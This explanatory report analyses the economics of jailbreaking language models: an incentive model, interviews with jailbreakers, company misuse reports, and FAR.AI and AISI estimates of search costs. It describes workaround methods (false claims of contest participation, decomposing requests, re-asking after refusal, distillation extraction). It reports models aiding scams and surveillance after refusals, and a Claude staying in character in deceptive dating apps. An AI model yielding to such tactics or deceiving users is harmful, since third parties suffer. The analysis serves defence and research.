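# Who jailbreaks language models and why: incentives, costs and markets

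## What is a jailbreak, and when is one worth making?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a deployed language model to give help its developer has set it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to them, by subscription or by the amount of text that goes in and out. A model that can explain how a vaccine works may also be able to explain a fair amount about growing the virus, so the companies train it to refuse some requests and add further checks. Getting past these safeguards takes money, time and skill, together called the search cost of a jailbreak. People who make that effort usually want something in return and usually have other ways of getting it. Economists can therefore treat jailbreaking much like burglary or tax evasion, as a choice people make when it benefits them more than the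 alternatives.

### What a model refuses

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its *Model Spec* (2025), and separate usage policies tell customers what they may do with the model. OpenAI admits in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully follow the rules.

Some requests are easy to classify. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Computer security requests are harder to classify because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorted these requests into four groups for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work such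 as penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's systems to find weak points, because it does not yet have good enough controls to limit such work to people it can trust. It classifies searching for flaws that other tools already find as low-risk, and debugging as benign.

The filters also block many harmless requests, on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" under which a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company accepts that this frustrates users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the biology filter works the same way and passes blocked requests to a less capable model. People who get refusals may therefore be doing ordinary work, and some of the demand for jailbreaks could come from them.

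### What stands behind the refusal

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) divides safeguards into those that restrict access to a capability the model has and those that keep the model from having it.

In refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, developers adjust the model, often using human feedback, until it declines harmful requests by itself. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate and usually smaller models that check the user's input and the model's output and can block either. Some monitoring happens afterwards, when the company reviews past use for patterns of abuse and closes accounts.

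Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data to keep a model from learning the capability, or try to erase the knowledge later, which researchers call unlearning. But much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current unlearning methods can be fragile and can affect a model's other abilities.

A jailbreak only makes sense if safeguards block access to capabilities the model has, and those capabilities are often substantial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

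Combining several safeguards blocks most jailbreaks, but not all. Anthropic reports that its first generation of filters cut the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the refused help, from 86% to 4.4%. Combining safeguards also makes it less clear what counts as a success. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots, claiming to have obtained useful information on explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic disputed the claim, as SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said Pliny had got past the model's own conversational refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was public information.

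That seems too strict as a definition. If training was supposed to prevent an answer and a prompt got it anyway, the prompt is a jailbreak, whichever layer failed. The point applies better to a jailbreak's value, because nobody needs to pay much for information they can find in a library.

### One answer, or a whole subject

Jailbreaks vary widely in reach. Anthropic describes some as entering only the safety margin, where the user gets something probably harmless that the filter would have blocked out of caution. Others unlock one specific harmful behavior. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a whole area of misuse, so its owner can reuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's filters, says such a jailbreak effectively converts the model into a variant without safeguards.

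"Most" needs a threshold before anyone can count universal jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set it at an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of the areas they tested, which ran from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. (The cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold between models.)

A dangerous project takes many answers, so a single success has limited value. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected the attackers it was considering to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. Suppose a project needs 20 answers and a jailbreak obtains each one with probability 0.75, independently. The chance of getting all 20 without a retry is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. At 0.99 per answer, it is about 82%. Real attackers can ask again, so the 0.3% figure understates their chances, but each retry takes time and gives the company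 another chance to detect them.

Reliability also substitutes for expertise, because a novice can't spot a wrong step in a synthesis the way a chemist can. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives this as one reason to worry about universal jailbreaks in particular.

### Stolen accounts and uncensored models

Sellers often put the word "jailbroken" on goods that involve no jailbreak. One of these is the stolen account. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a company's model and bills the account it belongs to. Someone who steals a key, or buys a stolen login, gets the model with its training and filters in place, and it refuses the thief whatever it would refuse the owner. What changes is who pays, and whose account the company closes. (An account with access to a less restricted version, such as Mythos, would be an exception.)

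An uncensored model is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision, with its safeguards removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove them by retraining the model for harmful uses, undoing its earlier safety training, or deleting the parts of the code that prevent misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls such safeguards "relatively easy to remove". The resulting model does not refuse, so its user does not need a jailbreak and has no account to lose. The developer cannot recall the model. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy still has it. The drawback is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, though they trail by months rather than years.

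A wrapper service can use either of these or a real jailbreak. It is a chatbot sold under its own name that passes requests to another company's model or to an open-weight model. The customer sees only a chat window, but how long the service lasts depends on what is behind it. A filter update can end a jailbreak, and canceling the key ends access through a stolen account, but neither affects an uncensored model running on the seller's own computer.

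### When a jailbreak pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) sets out the standard economic account of rule-breaking. A person commits an offense if they expect more utility from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Under this account, criminals want much the same things as everyone else but face different costs and rewards. Becker meant the analysis to cover traffic violations as well as murder, so it suits jailbreaking, which may break nothing more than a company's terms of use.

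Applied to jailbreaks, the rule is that a person makes or uses one when

V·q − (F/n + c + r) > U

where

- V is the value of a usable answer to that person;
- q is the chance of getting one, which is lower than the attack success rate if some of the answers that come through are wrong;
- F is the search cost, and n the number of uses over which the person spreads it;
- c is the cost of each use, in fees and time;
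- r is the expected penalty per use, such as a ban or prosecution;
- U is the net value of the best alternative, which might be an uncensored model, a textbook, a hired expert or dropping the idea.

Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as p·u(Y − f) + (1 − p)·u(Y), where Y is the income from it, p the probability of conviction, f the money equivalent of the punishment and u the person's utility function. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p·f, so the penalty term r is p times f. For example, a 1% chance of a loss worth $500 has an expected cost of $5 per use. Becker shows that for people who like risk, raising p deters more than raising f by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk.

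Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves. An answer is worth $100 and the jailbreak gets it half the time, so V·q is $50. Finding the jailbreak cost $200. Each use costs $1 and carries an expected penalty of $5, and the best alternative nets $30. Over 10 uses the search cost comes to $20 a use, the jailbreak nets 50 − (20 + 1 + 5) = $24, and the alternative wins. Over 100 uses the search cost falls to $2 a use, the jailbreak nets 50 − (2 + 1 + 5) = $42, and the jailbreak wins. It overtakes the alternative at 15 uses. No amount of reuse lifts the figure above $44, though, so an alternative worth $45 would beat this jailbreak for good. (Someone who copies a working jailbreak for nothing gets the $44 from the first use.)

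Users can't choose n freely, because a company that learns of a jailbreak can block it. In June 2026 it emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If the jailbreak in the example stopped working after ten uses, a user who had planned on a hundred would have done better with the alternative.

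The Amazon case also shows how much depends on U. The US government responded to the finding with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, but if its tests were sound, anyone who wanted to find those particular flaws had little reason to jailbreak Fable 5.

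A draft severity scale that Anthropic published soon afterwards fits the rule fairly well. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools (roughly, the gap between V·q and U), how many tasks it works on (which raises n), how much effort it takes to turn into an attack (mostly c) and how easily an attacker can obtain it (F). For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today the same output scores zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale has no term for r, perhaps because it grades the technique, not the user.

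### What the rule leaves out

V and q are beliefs and can be wrong. Someone who mistakes a confident wrong answer for a right one will keep jailbreaking even when it isn't worthwhile. Becker did not assume perfect knowledge, so the rule still holds if V and q stand for what the person believes. Beliefs can also shift with the penalty, which is a harder problem. *Crime and Punishment Again* (1986) models people who need to justify their own honesty to themselves. If punishment is mild, they need some other reason for staying out of crime, so they may come to underestimate what they would gain from it. Harsher punishment removes that need and can therefore raise the crime rate. We don't know whether jailbreakers think like this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a larger r always means fewer jailbreaks.

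Some people jailbreak models without wanting the answer. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on the economics of cyberattacks, covers only attackers who want money, but notes that people also develop exploits for other reasons, including national security. Becker's offenders earn an income that is "monetary plus psychic", so V could in principle include the pleasure of solving a puzzle, status among other jailbreakers, or the satisfaction of acting on a principle, such as that no company should decide what adults may read. But the rule would then fit any behavior, since we could always assume enough psychic income to explain it. The rule also counts the hours that make up F against jailbreaking, but for someone who enjoys the search, those hours are part of the reward, and a stronger safeguard may be more interesting to break.

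## Who jailbreaks language models, and what do they want?

A jailbreaker's motive largely determines which alternatives they would accept, and so how hard they will try. The table groups jailbreakers by motive.

| Group | What a jailbreak gives them | What might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Amusement, a solved puzzle, an audience | Another puzzle |
| Users who want erotic or violent fiction | The text | An uncensored model |
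| Objectors on principle | A public demonstration | An argument without one |
| Professionals who get refusals for lawful work | A finished task | Verified access, or another model |
| Researchers | A flaw to publish or fix | Work on open-weight models |
| Criminals | Money | Older tools, hired help |
| Violent extremists | Advice on weapons and attacks | Manuals, human trainers |
| State operators | Intelligence, propaganda, weapons software | More staff |
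| Rival AI companies | Training data | Their own research |

One person can belong to several groups. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company shut down, an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them also claimed to have collected bug bounties from two of the victims, of $2,000 and $5,000. (A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw.)

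### Hobbyists and researchers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release set off a wave of jailbreaking. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk.

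Inie and colleagues held loosely structured video interviews in which they asked people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. The researchers then labeled passages in almost 27 hours of recordings and grouped the labels into categories. This method, called grounded theory, builds an explanation from the material instead of testing one fixed in advance. It is good for finding out which motives exist, but not for measuring how common they are. The researchers mostly avoid exact counts and use "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13 and "some" for 4 to 6.

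Most of the interviewees jailbroke models for fun. Many mentioned curiosity, and many worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in the open. Inie and colleagues class these motives as intrinsic. The extrinsic motives were professional (a salary or the hope of being hired) and social (mainly attention online). One interviewee asked ChatGPT to rewrite "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

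The researchers treat goals separately from motives. Some people wanted material to post. Others wanted to find risks, such as leaked passwords or biased answers, so that developers would keep them out of later systems. Both hobbyists and members of company red teams, which attack a model on its developer's behalf, had this goal. Others played games with a fixed target, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, explain how to raise the dead or describe how to turn the world into paper clips.

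Someone playing such a game has no use for the recipe, and a model that provided it immediately would spoil the game. Hobbyists also spend little time on each attack. Most interviewees who weren't professionals estimated that an attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to do harm, but this is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general. Inie and colleagues admit that people would be unlikely to tell them about crimes. They also define the activity they studied, which they call red teaming, as non-malicious and openly shared, so their study would have excluded a criminal who kept a jailbreak private. The sample is also old, from a time when one interviewee thought the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter.

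Even then, enthusiasts were not the only people who could jailbreak models. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people with no special training could do it, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

### People who want the answer

People who jailbreak models for erotic or violent fiction want the text itself, often a lot of it. The refusals can be fairly silly. One interviewee wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the comic-book character Drax. When he couldn't get it, he asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, and found that more entertaining. Inie and colleagues don't list erotica among the motives, but people may not mention it in a recorded video call with a researcher.

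Some people who jailbreak on principle think the models refuse too much, while others think the companies have too little control. One interviewee wanted to show people that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, does not have the technology under control. His concern was whether a company that tried to stop a model from doing something could succeed, and he didn't much care whether the model said racist things.

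Professionals have better alternatives to jailbreaking because AI companies want them as customers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a program through which Anthropic lets verified security workers do tasks that its filters would otherwise restrict, so testers who qualify have little reason to look for a jailbreak.

Others can't qualify. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military institute, would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer its models. The platform's developer treated refusals as a customer service problem and had the software send sensitive prompts to a competitor's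 model, so it didn't need a jailbreak to get them answered. The concern in Anthropic's biology cases is who employs the scientists. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and some of them may have been ordinary professionals annoyed by a filter.

It is hard to say how many people belong to each of these groups, even with logs of real conversations, which record what people ask for when nobody is interviewing them. A refused request is evidence that someone wanted the answer, but many people give up after a refusal instead of trying a jailbreak. People who expect a refusal may never ask, and those who know that researchers will read their chats may leave out the requests that matter here. The request also reveals little about the motive, because a novelist, a chemist, a drug cook and someone playing the game above could all type the same question about methamphetamine.

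Contests collect many jailbreaks, but they reveal little about what jailbreakers want because the organizers choose the target. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues discuss, the aim was almost always to make the model print a specific phrase that nobody would want outside the contest.

### Criminals, state operators and rival companies

AI companies' threat reports describe people with harmful or at least forbidden aims. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company warns that it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. The cases are still useful because they show that many of these people didn't need a jailbreak.

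In 2025 Google reported that some attackers posed as security researchers, or as students in hacking competitions, to get help from its Gemini models. One asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused on safety grounds. According to Google, the attacker then claimed to be in a hacking competition, got useful information, and kept using the story for several weeks, including for phishing. This counts as a jailbreak because the attacker lied to get help that Gemini had just refused, although the lie took almost no effort to find.

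Others jailbroke a model by asking again after it refused. A user whom Anthropic links to Chinese local security services asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention, so the user did not need a jailbreak.

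Asking for harmless-looking parts is harder to classify as jailbreaking. If a developer lets its model build login pages for anyone, a phisher who asks for one hasn't jailbroken it. A model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building malware and phishing pages, but the actor had more success after breaking the work into small web development tasks. A group in northern Yemen combined this approach with lying, spreading its work on guidance software over many sessions and hiding what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

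In other cases, the requests gave the model little reason to refuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks of April 2026. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that the studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes romance scams. Claude refused to profile people for units linked to Iran's security forces, but it accepted many of their requests for surveillance software, including work on a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and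 collected users' identities.

Much of the misuse OpenAI has caught is office work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes criminals adding AI to their existing routines, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted fewer errors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on Russian operatives who ran a fake research center aimed at Latin America. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, while local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, did much of the research themselves. Correcting a scammer's grammar doesn't require a jailbreak. Forging a leaked document might if the user called it a forgery, but a user can ask for a memo in an official style without explaining why.

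Refusals and filters sometimes changed what people got. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted articles naming real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims attributed to anonymous sources. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on its stronger ones block such work. Anthropic thinks the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help.

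The most systematic search for a jailbreak described in Anthropic's report was by an AI lab trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Labs can train a model on the output of a better one, a practice called distillation, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially useful for this. Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning from rivals. The lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Such a campaign can reuse a working technique across so many requests that the search adds very little effort per request. One campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, attached a fixed prompt to its requests to draw out the reasoning. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026.

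### Boko Haram's AI units

Evidence from inside a terrorist group is rarer. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. The fighters named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and said they had used such tools to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

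According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the movement's main factions set up specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools and passed their questions to superiors. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to the camps of the faction aligned with Islamic State and taught selected commanders prompting and jailbreaking. One session had around 30 to 50 participants.

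Jailbreaks were part of the training, but the fighters didn't need them to get general information that a model would give anyone. Other requests, on explosives and attack planning, were the kind that safeguards should block. The former members did describe refusals, but said they were manageable. Trained users worked around them, asked the outside trainers for help or moved to another account. In terms of the rule for when a jailbreak is worthwhile, the trainers made jailbreaks easier to find and the spare accounts lowered the penalty.

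The fighters were sometimes wrong to trust the answers. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could get over trenches. Eighteen men died in training, and eight made the jump.

Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her interviewees had left the movement, and because access was so restricted, some may have been repeating what others told them. She also doesn't test whether the same methods would work against current safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems are built to refuse requests about weapons and violence.

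Outside tests suggest that many models would have answered without a jailbreak. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models to questions a terrorist might ask. The testers asked each question once, plainly, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Adam Hadley, the organization's director, said many of the models gave meaningful help towards making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner. People who can choose between models can start with whichever refuses least.

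Islamic State's sympathizers elsewhere seem less organized. DW cites two security researchers, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who found supporters of extremist groups using messaging channels to swap prompts, discuss how to get the responses they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Is most jailbreaking harmless?

People who say that most jailbreaking is harmless could mean most of the people who do it, most of the attempts or most of the expected harm. These can come apart a long way. For a group of N people who each make a attempts, with a success rate s and an average harm h per success, the expected harm is

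N·a·s·h

where h should include only harm that the group could not have done as easily without the jailbreak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 hobbyists make 10 attempts each and 10 criminals make 500 each. The criminals are 1% of the people but make 5,000 of the 14,900 attempts, about a third. If a hobbyist's attempt causes $1 of expected harm (s·h) and a criminal's causes $100, the criminals account for about 98% of the harm. Most jailbreakers and most attempts are then harmless, but we can infer almost nothing about the total damage from that.

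For people, the claim is probably right. Far more people are curious, bored or writing fiction than are running extortion schemes, and the barrier to trying is low. But this is a guess from the size of the populations. The interviews can't confirm it because they reached people who were willing to talk. Forums can't either, because they show whoever likes to post, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it. (A hobbyist who posts one may also end up supplying the criminal, in which case part of the harm belongs to both.)

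Company reports have the opposite bias, because they cover only people whom the company caught, investigated and thought worth writing about. They leave out people who got a meth recipe as a joke, used an uncensored model at home or hid well enough to avoid detection. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to classify. Of these, 69% had sought help building attack tools, mostly malware. The share the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may be getting more dangerous, but the researchers allow that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Also, a user banned for misuse has not necessarily jailbroken a model.

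Anthropic also points out that none of its misuse cases, except one distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models. Better safeguards may well be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was only released in June, so attackers had little time to misuse it before the report's period ended in August.

The number of attempts is even harder to judge, because even suspect users mostly do ordinary things. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them normal civilian science. It tied nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of those accounts were used only for routine freelance work.

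A small group almost certainly accounts for most of the expected harm, because a few operations caused the large losses in these reports. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. It is unclear how much of the harm is due to jailbreaks, since the dating apps needed none and several of the state operators got useful work from requests that Claude never refused.

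## How much does it cost to find a jailbreak?

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from ten minutes of an expert's time to more than $14,000 in fees. Part of the range exists because some models are far better defended than others. The rest exists because some researchers measure fees, while others measure working hours or computing power.

### Four models and 1,500 candidates

Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They put together 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half are technical questions whose answers have little use except to do harm, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

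The researchers then collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways, so they tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer specified by hand. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that passed that round went on to all 72, where they had to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

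The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The red-teamer's 500 candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. On Grok, about three in four of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with one in 16 of the random ones.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and neither found one for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly describes $58 as enough to find an attack that worked in every area. The jailbreaks found by random search mostly worked in only one area.

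### How the dollar figure works

A simple average is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI paid to find dozens of jailbreaks, some of them close copies of each other, and an attacker may need only one. So Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak for a given area. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

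The cost of finding a jailbreak is the price of each attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed. An attempt is one harmful request sent using one candidate jailbreak, and its price depends on the length of the text and the company's rates. The number of attempts depends on how common working jailbreaks are among the candidates. If one in 50 works, the attacker tries 50 on average.

The third factor is included because a jailbreak can succeed a few times by luck. One with a true success rate of 50% will still succeed on six or more of eight requests about 14% of the time. The researchers want to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of passing the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one. This takes 103 attempts. Distinguishing 80% from 75% at the same risks would take 441.

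Most candidates are nowhere near good enough, so it would be wasteful to try each of them 103 times. The modeled attacker screens them first, with eight requests each, and drops any that succeed on fewer than four. The full formula is

cost = c · [k + s(K − k)] · (V/W) · D

where

- c is the average price of an attempt;
- k is the number of attempts in the screen (8) and K the number in the full check (103);
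- s is the share of candidates that pass the screen;
- V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W the number expected to pass both the screen and the check;
- D is a correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 if the working jailbreaks have nothing in common and larger if they overlap.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one candidate in 50 works, one in ten passes the screen and D is 1. Without a screen, the search costs 50 × 103 × $0.02 = $103. With a screen, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the search costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.02 = $17.50. A long screen can save less than a short one. In FAR.AI's data, a single screening request cuts the median cost for Grok 4.5 from $925 to $129, while a screen of 30 requests cuts it only to $323.

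The researchers set D by comparing the building blocks in each pair of candidates, leaving out any that all candidates share. Ten working jailbreaks count as ten separate weaknesses if they have no overlap, but as only one if they are identical, in which case D is 10 and the estimated cost rises tenfold. In the example above, a D of 2 would raise the cost from $17.50 to $35.

This correction may not suit the attacker in the model. Someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool would find one of ten copies of the same idea as quickly as one of ten different ideas. The correction makes more sense for attackers with a different collection, who may not have that idea at all.

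The table gives the resulting estimates by area, for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full check on every candidate.

| Area | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
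| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. By the simple average, Grok is cheapest to jailbreak in cyber, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where the search succeeded. Near-duplicates are a likely reason for the difference.

Where the search found nothing, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,200. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the share that work could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row. An attacker would then have to try over 300 candidates on average. The bound depends heavily on how many candidates FAR.AI tried, and 2,000 failures would have roughly doubled it. The bound is the same for Fable 5 in every area and for Grok in biology, so it can't be used to tell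 which model is harder to break.

### What an attacker might pay instead

These prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. According to FAR.AI, a person could find some of the building blocks online in about fifteen minutes. But the attacker would also need software to combine and test them, a set of suitable requests and a way to grade thousands of answers. FAR.AI had experts from two outside companies review its technical requests. The $58 covers only fees for using the model, and FAR.AI warns that its figures are not market prices.

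Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The automated graders missed about 24% of the responses that people judged to be real jailbreaks, so the true number of working candidates is probably larger. An attacker may also accept a jailbreak that works 60% of the time and skip the 103-attempt check.

The test's biggest omission is adaptive methods, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and changes the attack. FAR.AI left them out because they cost too much to run across so many candidates and requests, though it expects them to work better against strong safeguards. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

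*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request hardly worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. The study counts individual answers, not universal jailbreaks, so it is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks in these models. But the results suggest that the search method matters, and $14,200 is a lower bound only for people who search the way FAR.AI did.

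### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

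The fortyfold difference comes from one pair of models in one of the best-defended areas. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and the type of misuse. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives an example in which finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. AISI sees almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

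In 2026, AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the system card for that model family, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions another. Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the filters had classified each request. An outsider would probably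 need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

These numbers don't form a trend, because the 7 hours were for biology, the 6 hours were for cyber, and AISI's access varied. Its experts have also gained experience and better tools, so they can probably do more in an hour in 2026 than they could in 2025. If so, safeguards could have improved even if the number of hours stayed the same.

### When money and time disagree

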